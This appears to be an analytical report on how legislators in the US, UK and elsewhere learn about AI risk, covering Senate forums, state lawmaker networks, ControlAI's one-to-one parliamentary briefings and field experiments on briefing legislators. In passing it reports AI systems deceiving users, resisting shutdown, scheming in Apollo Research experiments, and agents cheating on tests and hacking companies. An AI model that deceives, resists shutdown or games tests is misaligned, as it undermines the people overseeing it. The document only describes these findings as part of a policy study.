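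The eighth forum was the closest to AI safety. Schumer gave each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities that AI with human-level abilities would end in disaster or turn out well. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction, gave a figure in the double digits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that the outcome is for people to decide, not something to forecast like the weather. He also said that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. A senator would have learned a lot from that pattern, but hardly any attended, and outsiders can't check Russell's account because the session was private.

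Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Capps defended them because nobody was performing for the cameras. He has a point, since senators may find it easier to admit ignorance in private. But privacy is harder to justify when the guests stand to gain or lose billions from the rules under discussion. The hosts published the guest list and the experts' written statements, so the forums were less secret than some critics implied. The ban on questions at the first forum is harder to defend, because it made the session less useful to senators and no more open.

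In October the four hosts introduced an AI bill made up mostly of requests for reports and analyses. After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees to take over. The group published its policy roadmap in May 2024. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) describes a mostly critical reception. Axios (2024) reported that a coalition of civil society groups published a "shadow report" complaining of a process with "industry in the driver's seat". It is hard to point to any law that came out of the forums.

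### The House task force

The House tried a smaller group that had to agree on a report. In February 2024 the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed 12 members from each party to a task force on AI, led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat. Its members came from 20 House committees and heard from more than 100 experts. That December they published their report, which made 85 recommendations. It is 253 pages long according to NOTUS and 273 according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025).

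Don Beyer, a Democratic member, told Nextgov that all 24 members had endorsed 14 specific bills. Some got through committee, but none reached a full House vote in that Congress "for strange but real reasons". By late May 2025 their sponsors had reintroduced all of them, but no committee had taken one up. In April 2026 Lieu and Obernolte tried again with a single package of more than 20 bipartisan proposals. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Lieu's office, lists mostly uncontroversial aims, such as voluntary standards, shared research facilities and training for workers.

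Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the 85 recommendations became law. A tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026), last updated in August, lists one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act against non-consensual intimate images, but the tracker covers only selected topics. The number is probably small, because the task force's leaders were still trying to pass many of its ideas 16 months after the report.

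The task force shows that agreement among 24 members can achieve little by itself. They could not make committee chairs hold a vote, and Johnson, who had helped appoint them, had other priorities for the House floor. Much of the cooperation between the parties on AI also "ground to a halt" within three years, Magaziner told NOTUS.

The task force may have had more effect through its members than through its report. In July 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had not served on it, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI that would also limit what states can regulate. Bill Foster and Eric Burlison, who both sat on the task force, are on Roe's list of members of Congress who take AGI seriously. But, as with Stanford's boot camp, there is a selection problem: party leaders probably chose members who already cared about AI, so the task force may not explain their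 views or later work.

### State lawmakers and their hosts

State legislators have organised themselves more thoroughly than members of Congress. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, began planning a national working group on AI in May 2023, and more than 60 lawmakers started meeting that September. By October 2024 the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had over 200 members from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Members of both parties sat on its steering committee. The group brought outside experts into some sessions and limited others to lawmakers and staff.

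Maroney hoped that shared definitions would address the technology industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Sharing drafts had already saved lawmakers work. His 2024 bill failed in Connecticut but became the model for Colorado's law on AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Virginia's legislature then passed a bill based on Colorado's law and a model bill from the working group, the National Law Review reported, but the governor vetoed it. These bills dealt mainly with discrimination rather than loss of control over AI.

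Lawmakers who copy a bill also copy its weak points. Free-market groups feared that the required assessments would slow innovation, according to the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*. Consumer groups objected that a company could avoid the requirements through "sufficient human review", which might mean one employee approving whatever the AI system produced. Critics could make the same argument in every state with a similar bill.

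Free-market groups also criticised the working group's host, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that gets over 90% of its funding from the private sector. Some critics of state regulation accused it of importing European-style rules. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) called itself a neutral facilitator and said lawmakers set the agenda. In February 2025 it withdrew, saying misperceptions of the working group might damage its own non-partisan reputation. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, then demanded answers about its federal grants and called it a key player in creating a Texas AI bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*). The think tank had already denied any role in that bill and said the bill's sponsor had worked with a conservative group.

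A host can have a lot of influence without writing legislation, because it often suggests speakers, circulates drafts and decides who hears about the next meeting. But this working group carried on after its host left, so it probably did not exist only because of its host. In May 2025 members were drafting an open letter against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws and looking for Republicans to sign it, as Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) reported. When the Senate dropped the ban in July, a Texas Republican and two Democrats said they would renew their bipartisan work.

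Other hosts have since come forward, including Princeton University, which opened a State AI Policy Forum in September 2025 with a steering committee of legislators. Its sessions are by invitation only, and participants can use what they hear but not say who said it (Kshirsagar, *The State AI Policy Forum*, 2025). A university is a less obvious target for criticism than a company-funded think tank, though lawmakers should still ask who pays for the sessions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that openly promotes AI regulation, began offering policy expertise to state lawmakers in September 2026 (Route Fifty, *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*, 2026).

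Future Caucus, a nonprofit for younger politicians, set up a task force of six Democratic and six Republican state lawmakers in October 2025. The task force planned public hearings and closed briefings. Its leaders are Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat. Fiefia tells Republican colleagues that "guardrails are different from roadblocks" (Jenkins, 2025, *Q&A*). As a Democrat, Priestley would struggle to make that case to Utah Republicans.

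Three months later the advocacy group Encode AI gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign, and within days Fiefia introduced an AI safety bill in Utah that the group supported. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) found similar bills from Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee, all requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. Encode and another nonprofit, the Secure AI Project, had registered lobbyists in all three states and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska by mid-March. The donation is weak evidence that anyone bought the Utah bill, because Fiefia had been working on AI for months and had named transparency as a priority. The similarity between the bills is better evidence of outside influence, and suggests that advocacy groups can carry ideas from one Republican-led state to another even where the lawmakers have little contact.

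### The "Frontier AI Legislators" chat

In March 2026, Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* described a private group of Democratic state lawmakers on the messaging app Signal, called "Frontier AI Legislators". Members share and edit bill text and compare what lobbyists have told them. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, founded the group in 2025. Its nine members came from New York, Massachusetts, Illinois, Colorado, Vermont, California and Rhode Island.

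Bores said that lobbyists went from state to state "sometimes saying different things to different people". Legislators can't discover this without hearing from colleagues in other states. Priestley, who also belongs to the chat, said that often only one or two people in a statehouse lead on AI, which can be "a very isolating experience".

The chat also influenced New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced AI systems. Bores and the co-sponsor thought negotiations had weakened a section on outside audits of AI companies. Other members of the chat feared that every later audit law would be held to the same low standard. The sponsors removed the section partly for that reason and saved it for another bill. Bores is the only source for this account, but it is the most specific example of lawmakers' conversations changing the text of a law.

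New York gave up a weak audit rule partly to protect possible laws elsewhere. That may have been wise, but the problem with the secrecy is that New Yorkers couldn't see the argument or object to it at the time. Still, legislators have always talked in private, and they can hardly discuss a lobbyist's tactics with the lobbyist in the room. Bores could have met most of this objection by explaining the choice publicly when he made it.

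The chat had no Republican members when Axios reported on it. This is a small problem in the members' own states, because Democrats control all seven legislatures. It is a bigger problem for their hope of coordinating on a national standard, which would need support in Republican states or in Congress. A small group that mostly agrees can settle bill text quickly, but a slower group with members from both parties produces text that more states could pass. Bores and Priestley belong to both kinds of group, because they also sit on the Future Caucus task force. Because of this overlap, adding up the membership of all these groups would overstate how many legislators are involved.

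### A joint statement from three states

In September 2026 the five lead sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California jointly and publicly asked the leading AI companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies, and said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

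The laws behind the statement already shared some text. Illinois's bill borrowed from earlier legislation in other states, as Fortune (2026) reported. But laws are public, so their sponsors could have borrowed from each other without a private network.

The statement has no legal force, and legislators rarely ask companies to do what their own laws do not require. But speaking together gave the five some political protection, because it is harder to dismiss any of them as a lone alarmist. Leading the Future, a campaign operation that opposes strict AI rules, had started with $100m and planned to work first in California, Illinois, New York and Ohio, according to *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025). Three of those four are the sponsors' own states. A joint statement can't stop a campaign group from spending heavily against one of the five at the next election.

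### Contacts between countries

Lawmakers in different countries can copy less from each other because their legal systems and powers vary so much, but they can compare how they deal with the same companies. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, arranged a 90-minute webinar, *Extreme risks from AI*, which covered dangers including loss of human control. The listed speakers include Trahan, members of the Canadian and Romanian parliaments, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament.

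Lasting contacts between lawmakers need someone to maintain them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, created a parliamentary group on AI in 2020 and describes it as the first international network of legislators devoted to AI policy. It re-established the group in 2026, which suggests it had lapsed.

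## What happens when campaigners brief lawmakers one by one?

Lawmakers can persuade each other about AI once a few have been persuaded. ControlAI has tried to persuade those first few in the UK since late 2024 by asking parliamentarians for private meetings, one at a time. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* divides the method into five steps. The group contacts lawmakers who don't know it, briefs them, asks them to sign its campaign statement, encourages them to speak publicly, and helps them act in Parliament. These steps are close to the ladder of outcomes, except that none of them includes checking what the lawmaker has learned.

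Nearly every account of this work comes from ControlAI or its allies. García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians. lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They disclose all this. Outsiders can check the signatures, because supporters' names appear on ControlAI's website, but not what happened in the meetings or why a lawmaker signed.

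### Getting a meeting

ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for members already interested in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others too. More of them accepted than she expected. She follows up relentlessly, because a busy member may not have seen the first few emails, and reports that nobody has been angry and some have thanked her. Researchers who survey politicians also recommend persistence. But the lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody minds, since annoyed members can delete her emails more easily than complain.

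In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Lawmakers attended 126, and the other 14 were for staffers only. MPs made up 42% of the total, peers 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

About 59 of the briefings were with MPs, enough to reach 9% of the Commons. ControlAI's founder writes that the group began by contacting all UK lawmakers (Miotti, 2026). If so, roughly nine in ten MPs had not taken up the offer after 17 months. Those who did were probably more curious about AI than the rest, so their reactions are a poor guide to how the others would respond.

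### What lawmakers didn't know

Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so. García Martínez sometimes met people who assumed that someone must have built in every behaviour. Others thought that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. One staffer had found ChatGPT "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones", and so found warnings about superintelligence hard to take seriously.

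An American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver, quoted by García Martínez, found similar gaps in knowledge in Washington. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. One House member didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model works, and the director of a member's local office wanted help explaining what a data centre is.

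### Explaining extinction in 45 minutes

García Martínez opens with the one-sentence statement that AI scientists and company heads signed in 2023, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She avoids opening with her own claim that AI could cause human extinction, because a lawmaker would naturally ask how, and an adviser from a campaign group has little authority to answer. She puts the list of signatories on the table and explains who some of them are, such as the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Lawmakers read through the names, and some remark that Bill Gates is among them.

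García Martínez then asks what could have worried these people, which leads to how developers make AI. Her main point is that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train a neural network on large amounts of data and can learn little about how it works by inspecting the result. Lawmakers who understand this find it less strange that a system might behave in ways its developers didn't intend. She then describes the move from AI tools to agents that act with little instruction, and experiments by Apollo Research in which AI models schemed. She brings newspaper articles about such findings, and lawmakers often ask to keep them.

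This order suits someone new to the subject. It also has a political purpose, because lawmakers who support a campaign will have to defend it to constituents and colleagues. García Martínez therefore prefers a few simple arguments they can repeat over a detailed case they will forget. She keeps about 80% of the briefing constant and uses the rest to try new examples. She tests new arguments first on staffers, who ask more questions than their bosses and are more open about what they don't understand.

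García Martínez also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. Lawmakers usually accept the comparison quickly. A sceptic could reply that engineers know how to calculate the load a bridge will bear, while nobody knows how to prove that a very capable AI system is safe. Applying the same rule could therefore stop the most advanced AI altogether. ControlAI would presumably welcome that result for superintelligence, but a lawmaker who likes the comparison may not realise that the rule could have this effect.

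### Answering objections

Some lawmakers suspect that technology bosses exaggerate the danger of AI to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern. She replies that many of those giving warnings have nothing to sell, that Hinton left Google to speak out, and that some AI company employees were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to do the same. This is a good answer to the charge of hype, though it doesn't show that the warnings are correct.

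One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. García Martínez suggests answering with a question, such as whether boards always prevent harm. Other lawmakers doubted that governments could control AI when they hadn't even removed videos of suicides from the internet. She tells them this is a reason to act before a technology is released, because nobody can uninvent it afterwards.

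Lawmakers also ask about China. In a reply to a reader, García Martínez argued that racing to build a technology nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. The reply didn't cover what the UK or the United States should do if China races anyway. ControlAI's broader answer is an international agreement, since extinction would be as bad for China as for anyone else. Questions about China probably come up more in Washington, where several Republicans on Roe's list take AGI seriously because they fear losing to China.

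### Giving lawmakers something to do

During one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." A single MP can press for a better bus service but can't do much to prevent superintelligence. García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier in the conversation. Orpheus16, a reader who had discussed AI risk with congressional staffers in 2023, told her that more and more of the policymakers he met understood the problem at least a little but were unsure what to do.

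García Martínez also learned to slow down. Before a short meeting that was already running late, an MP offered to buy coffee. She declined, but her colleague accepted, and the MP joined a long queue. The colleague explained afterwards that visitors who have time only for their talking points look as if they want to make a sale and leave. Lawmakers need to trust campaigners before taking a political risk for their cause. García Martínez thinks admitting the limits of your expertise builds that trust better than sounding confident.

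### The same message for every party

García Martínez expected Conservative and Labour members to react differently, but found that their backgrounds mattered more than their party. Studying computer science, working on related legislation and having a child in the technology industry each made a difference, as did an interest in problems that require countries to cooperate, such as climate change.

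ControlAI gives every party the same account of the risk and asks for the same thing, though the wording differs slightly because Labour is in government. It asks Labour members to keep their promise to put safety commitments into law, and Conservatives to hold the government to it. García Martínez argues that a group that adapts its message to please someone will lose that person's trust once the inconsistency comes out.

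This is sound advice, but her findings on party may not apply in the United States. British parties had not yet taken opposing positions on AI, and the Labour government kept the AI safety institute that the Conservatives had set up. Republicans and Democrats already disagree about regulation.

### Why ask for a signature?

At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asks the lawmaker to sign a statement with three parts. The first notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The second contrasts specialised AI, which helps science, medicine and public services, with superintelligent AI, which would compromise national and global security. The third calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

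The statement is milder than it looks. Signatories repeat what eminent people have said about extinction but do not estimate the risk themselves. They ask the government for something it has already promised, and the statement does not mention a ban.

ControlAI wants the signature partly because polite praise means little. Parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, but signing a public list carries a small risk. The list also creates what campaigners call common knowledge. An MP who worries privately about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking odd, and the list shows that colleagues take the same worry seriously.

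In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour compare the process to a company's sales funnel. Each step has a number that staff can try to raise, and each signature makes the next one easier to get. They claim that with such clear numbers, nobody can fool themselves about their progress.

That claim is too strong. The number of signatures can rise while the signatories' understanding stays the same, and staff with a target to meet may put more effort into friendly lawmakers than into influential ones. A reader raised this problem on the forum LessWrong, under the paper's original title, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. ControlAI replied that it had changed its goals before and was already pursuing more ambitious ones for lawmakers.

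One of these new goals is the fourth step, the public statement. ControlAI counts the times a lawmaker it has briefed later mentions AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence in public. Miotti and colleagues put the UK total at 21, when about 120 lawmakers had signed. Even if each statement came from a different signatory, fewer than one in five had made one. Public statements are still a better measure than signatures, because speaking takes more effort than signing. But the count includes any such statement made after a briefing, whether or not the briefing prompted it.

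The fifth step includes debates, amendments and a bill to prevent superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

### "Nobody will add their name"

When ControlAI showed a draft of the statement to staffers and MPs, they all warned that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez found this discouraging and at times believed them. ControlAI kept the word anyway, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

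Her lesson is to ask how many people gave a piece of advice, and to require more evidence before changing a central message than before changing a minor detail. That is sensible as long as the group also decides in advance what would change its mind. Otherwise, it could dismiss any amount of unwelcome feedback as too little.

The advisers were wrong that nobody would sign. They may still have been right that the word puts some lawmakers off, but ControlAI didn't test this by offering a comparable group a version without it. A milder text might have attracted 200 signatures, though colleagues would have learned less from each one about what the signatory believed.

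### From ten signatures to a hundred

García Martínez describes support growing in three phases. The first ten or so signatures came slowly, because nobody wanted to go first and the team was still learning how to explain the problem. Support then grew steadily to between 40 and 50 signatures as the team held more briefings. After that it spread faster, as supporters introduced colleagues and MPs found it easier to take part once people they trusted had done so.

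The published numbers fit this account. By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians, and one in three, or about 25, had signed. At least 75 more signatures came during the next 70 or so briefings, up to February 2026. Those briefings could account for all the new signatures only if practically everyone who attended had signed.

lgonza gives a signing rate of about 48.5% for lawmakers who did not already support the campaign before their meeting. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatures and had held a little over 160 meetings. If each meeting was with one new lawmaker, briefings would account for about

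0.485 × 160 ≈ 78

signatures. The other 47 or so lawmakers, more than a third, would have signed before or without a meeting. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that much of the campaign's growth came from outside the briefing room.

It doesn't show that colleagues were the reason. ControlAI's emails from constituents increased in the second half of 2025, and the team's pitch had probably improved. García Martínez also mentions that sexualised deepfakes had made AI's harms harder to ignore and that AI's rapid progress was becoming visible in daily life. ControlAI could learn more by asking each new supporter how they first heard of the campaign and who, if anyone, encouraged them to sign.

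### Emails from constituents

ControlAI's website has a tool that helps people write to their lawmakers about superintelligence. Miotti reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and the UK used such tools to send over 160,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2026. ControlAI also encourages supporters to join its local "citizens chapters".

Emails seem to have little direct effect on signatures. lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from the UK mailing list led five to ten parliamentarians to sign without any other contact, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The email tool also can't do much to reach peers, who have no constituents but made up more than a third of those briefed.

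An email may help even if it doesn't lead to a signature. An aide who has seen six messages about superintelligence has a reason to accept ControlAI's invitation, and an MP can more easily justify spending time on AI if voters have asked about it. García Martínez believes the messages made the issue more salient. This is plausible, but ControlAI would need to compare MPs who received many messages with similar MPs who received few to know how much the messages helped.

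### Canada, Germany and the United States

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months, according to lgonza. ControlAI's page gives a later total of more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, including 34 in February 2026. The group also has one employee in Germany.

In Canada, one person reached a large part of the national parliament, but this is weak evidence that anyone could. Miotti and colleagues call Canada the best proof that most reasonably smart and motivated people can learn to do this work, because their employee there, Samuel Buteau, had no experience in policy. But Buteau had spent more than ten years in AI research and had worked with Bengio, whose name is among those ControlAI shows to lawmakers. Many Canadian lawmakers would accept a meeting with someone of that background more readily than with a recent graduate.

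ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for these newer campaigns also goes further than the British one. It treats superintelligence as a national security priority and calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit its development.

The American briefings differ in that they mostly reach staffers. The equivalent of a little over one full-time employee met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. lgonza says this took about nine months, while Miotti and colleagues say five. Members of Congress have more aides than MPs do and are harder to see in person. A staffer may understand the briefing better and remember it longer, but can't sign on the member's behalf without asking, so signature counts are a less useful measure of progress in Washington.

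With a budget of $50m a year, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief members of Congress, enough to offer every member a meeting within three to six months. A reader asked whether the third, fourth and fifth recruits would be as successful as the first. Miotti expects them to do at least as well, because they will have better materials and a list of existing supporters to show. That may be true initially, but the most interested lawmakers tend to accept first, so eventually only the reluctant ones will be left.

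Miotti and colleagues also estimate that $50m a year would give them about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban. They admitted that the number was mostly gut feeling and removed it from the title after readers complained. Their plans for more staff deserve much more confidence than their forecast of the result.

### Groups that ask for less

Other advocates describe similar dangers but ask for less. Alon Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, a set of handouts for meetings with congressional offices, includes the 2023 extinction statement and examples of AI systems misbehaving, but bases its policy proposals on national security powers the US government already has. An office may be able to press an agency to use one of these powers without waiting for a new law or treaty.

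Torres's approach still draws heavily on ControlAI's. Torres's *Cheat Sheet* lists García Martínez's second report as a resource, but wrongly describes her 140 meetings as congressional briefings. One of the figures it suggests mentioning is a 10 to 25% chance of civilisational catastrophe, which it attributes to the head of Anthropic.

Whistleblower protection, which Mass_Driver discussed with congressional offices, is even narrower. A staffer can quickly understand the gap in the law and draft a bill to close it, and a member can support that bill without any opinion about extinction. Encode AI's campaign for published safety plans, which Republican legislators in Utah took up, has the same advantage. Neither measure would stop a company from building superintelligence, and ControlAI fears that governments will settle for such half-measures.

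Two groups have put different messages to Canadian parliamentary committees. Connor Leahy, who now leads ControlAI's American work, told MPs that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil, according to the House of Commons of Canada's transcript. A witness from another group also warned of a global crisis, but proposed preparing for it "in a manner that also addresses current risks" (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). The second message gives an MP who is worried about jobs or deepfakes a reason to get involved, but the danger is that the MP then works only on those issues.

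Nobody appears to have compared how many lawmakers each approach wins over, or what they do afterwards.

### Does leading with extinction give lawmakers only one side?

ControlAI tells lawmakers that superintelligence could kill everyone and that countries should prohibit its development. Many informed people reject at least one of these claims. The House of Lords Library noted that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk, and most of IST's respondents thought extinction within 50 years very unlikely. A lawmaker who hears only ControlAI's briefing could easily come away with little idea that many informed people disagree.

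The campaigners have several replies. Miotti and colleagues argue that vague unease about AI leads to weak policies. In their view, a ban would have serious economic and military disadvantages, which governments will accept only if they understand that survival is at stake. They also say too few of the experts who fear extinction tell politicians so plainly. García Martínez adds that lawmakers deserve to hear what campaigners really believe, and that technology companies already tell them about AI's benefits. lgonza found that industry representatives outnumbered others by almost nine to one in the UK technology department's meetings about AI, though these meetings were with ministers, not ordinary MPs.

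The argument from honesty is the best of these. A group that believes everyone may die would mislead lawmakers if it talked only about chatbots and jobs. But a group can be honest about its own view and also explain that others disagree, which ControlAI doesn't always do. García Martínez writes that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably", as if this were settled.

The 2023 statement also supports only part of ControlAI's case. Its signatories agreed that extinction risk deserves priority, but they did not call for a ban, and some of them run companies building ever more powerful AI. Similarly, the UK lawmakers signed a call for regulation, not a ban. But ControlAI writes on its homepage that prohibiting superintelligence can prevent extinction, and then that more than 100 UK lawmakers support its campaign, so readers could conclude that all of them want a ban. ControlAI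 could fix this by separately listing the lawmakers who have called for one.

Another objection in the LessWrong discussion is that warning politicians about superintelligence may make them want it. The reader who raised it pointed out that fear of AI had helped motivate the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and predicted that governments would respond by racing for military and social control. ControlAI's side replied that founders and researchers tend to build things, while democracies spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution. Another reader cited limits on nuclear weapons as a political success, and someone replied that politics had also produced the weapons.

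Briefing lawmakers on AI's power could make them want to build it faster, as some members of Congress already do. But those members reached that view without ControlAI's help, and companies will keep telling lawmakers about AI's power whether or not campaigners do. A briefing that explains loss of control at least gives them a reason to doubt that whoever builds superintelligence first could use it.

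## What do experiments show about reaching lawmakers?

About half of the lawmakers who met ControlAI without already supporting it later signed its statement, but they had all chosen to take the meeting. A field experiment avoids this selection problem by randomly choosing which lawmakers receive a briefing or an email during their normal work.

Suppose a group picks 100 members at random from a legislature of 200 and offers them a briefing. Thirty accept, and 12 of them later mention AI in a debate, as do seven of the 70 who decline. Of the 100 members who were not invited, 16 also mention AI. Because the invitations were random, the fair comparison is between the 19 invited members who mention AI and the 16 uninvited members who do. The offer produced about three extra speakers, or one for every ten briefings. Briefed members are four times as likely to mention AI as those who declined,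 but that difference doesn't measure the briefing's effect, because members chose whether to accept.

Even those three could be due to chance, since the margin of error on a comparison this small is about 10 percentage points. Experiments on legislatures are hard to do well because legislatures have few members. Researchers have dealt with this by either emailing thousands of offices or testing many bills on each legislator.

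### Emails about AI to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested emails about AI. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices and invite them to a webinar that December. Some offices received a story, and others received factual information with fact sheets. The control group received a description of the think tank and a link to its website. Each type of email had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

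An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher with expert information and 34% higher with stories. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work as well as expert information, even on a technical subject. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one among both Republicans and Democrats.

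The number of extra offices behind those percentages depends on how many engaged in the control group. Schiff and Schiff's later article about the experiment also gives only a relative increase, of 30% for stories. The table shows what 28% and 34% would mean at three invented control-group engagement rates, if each type of email went to a third of the offices, or about 2,430.

| Control group's engagement rate | Control | Expert information | Story | Extra offices from a story |
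|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 73 | 93 | 98 | 25 |
| 5% | 122 | 156 | 163 | 41 |
| 10% | 243 | 311 | 326 | 83 |

Only about 2% of offices answered the survey that Jacobson and colleagues sent that December, so the true rate may have been low, although a click takes less effort than a questionnaire. If it was 3%, a campaigner would need to send about 100 emails with a story to engage one more office than the plain email would. Stories would engage only five more offices out of 2,430 than fact sheets would, so the choice between them hardly matters.

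The control email may also have been a weak comparison. It linked to an organisation's website, while the others offered something specific to read, so part of the increase may be because people would rather click on a story or a fact sheet than on a home page. Since every office received an email, the experiment can't show how much an email achieves compared with no contact.

Engagement was higher in legislatures with long sessions and plenty of staff than in those that meet for perhaps a month a year. It was also higher in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. These traits were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the states could explain either pattern. Schiff and Schiff see the first pattern as a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most. A group that judges its emails by clicks will tend to focus on well-staffed legislatures,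 and may have to phone or visit the others. The second pattern is less useful now that legislators in almost every state have introduced AI bills.

### Briefing legislators in person

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) measured an outcome closer to a decision. Zelizer worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group in a state legislature that the dissertation does not name, and briefed 76 of the 99 members of the lower house on bills to help veterans. For each legislator, Zelizer randomly chose four of 16 bills to discuss and left the other 12 for comparison. This gave 1,216 combinations of legislator and bill, far more than the 76 observations from comparing 38 briefed legislators with 38 others.

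Each briefing came with a short research report on the problem, the cost and the change to the law. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. All but two of the 76 received their briefing in person, so there was hardly any self-selection.

The outcome was cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly adds their name to a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018), a journal article on the same experiment, describes this as a 60% increase. That is about five percentage points, or roughly 16 extra cosponsorships from 74 meetings. The 95% range for the increase is about 1 to 10 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small.

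The briefings worked mainly on legislators who had often backed the same sponsor's other bills, and made little difference to those who rarely had. If the same is true of AI safety, briefings will mostly win over lawmakers who were already inclined to agree, and reluctant lawmakers will need a different approach.

One bill contained a serious drafting error, and the briefings on it were critical. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, and 93% of the legislators without a briefing voted for the bill. Support was about 17 points lower among those with a briefing. Zelizer warns against reading too much into one bill chosen after the fact, but the result suggests that legislators paid attention to what the briefings said and weren't just grateful for a visit.

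### What colleagues add

In the second year, Zelizer repeated the briefings with 81 legislators and 16 new bills to test whether legislators also take cues from each other. Most of the legislators shared office suites, so Zelizer could check whether briefing one legislator also affected their officemate. The table combines both years and shows the change in cosponsorship in percentage points, with margins of error calculated from Zelizer's standard errors.

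| Who was due a briefing on the bill | All bills | Bills that reached the floor | Bills that failed in committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislator | +4.5 (±3.7) | +3.4 (±6.5) | +5.2 (±4.3) |
| An officemate | +3.5 (±3.1) | +8.6 (±5.7) | +0.3 (±3.7) |
| Both | +11.8 (±5.7) | +13.9 (±9.8) | +9.5 (±7.1) |

Zelizer calculates that briefing a legislator's officemate had 79% of the effect of briefing the legislator directly. That number is too precise given the estimates' wide margins of error, but the effect on officemates is unlikely to be due to chance. This effect appeared only for bills that reached the floor, perhaps because legislators ask a colleague for advice only when they have to vote. Few legislatures are about to vote on superintelligence, so this kind of influence may be weaker for AI safety than the overall figure implies.

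No legislator in the study shared an office with a member of the other party, and many had chosen to sit near friends. Information that spreads between officemates may therefore never cross party lines. Rogowski and Sinclair used the lottery for offices in Congress and found no sizeable influence between office neighbours, so friendship may matter more than proximity.

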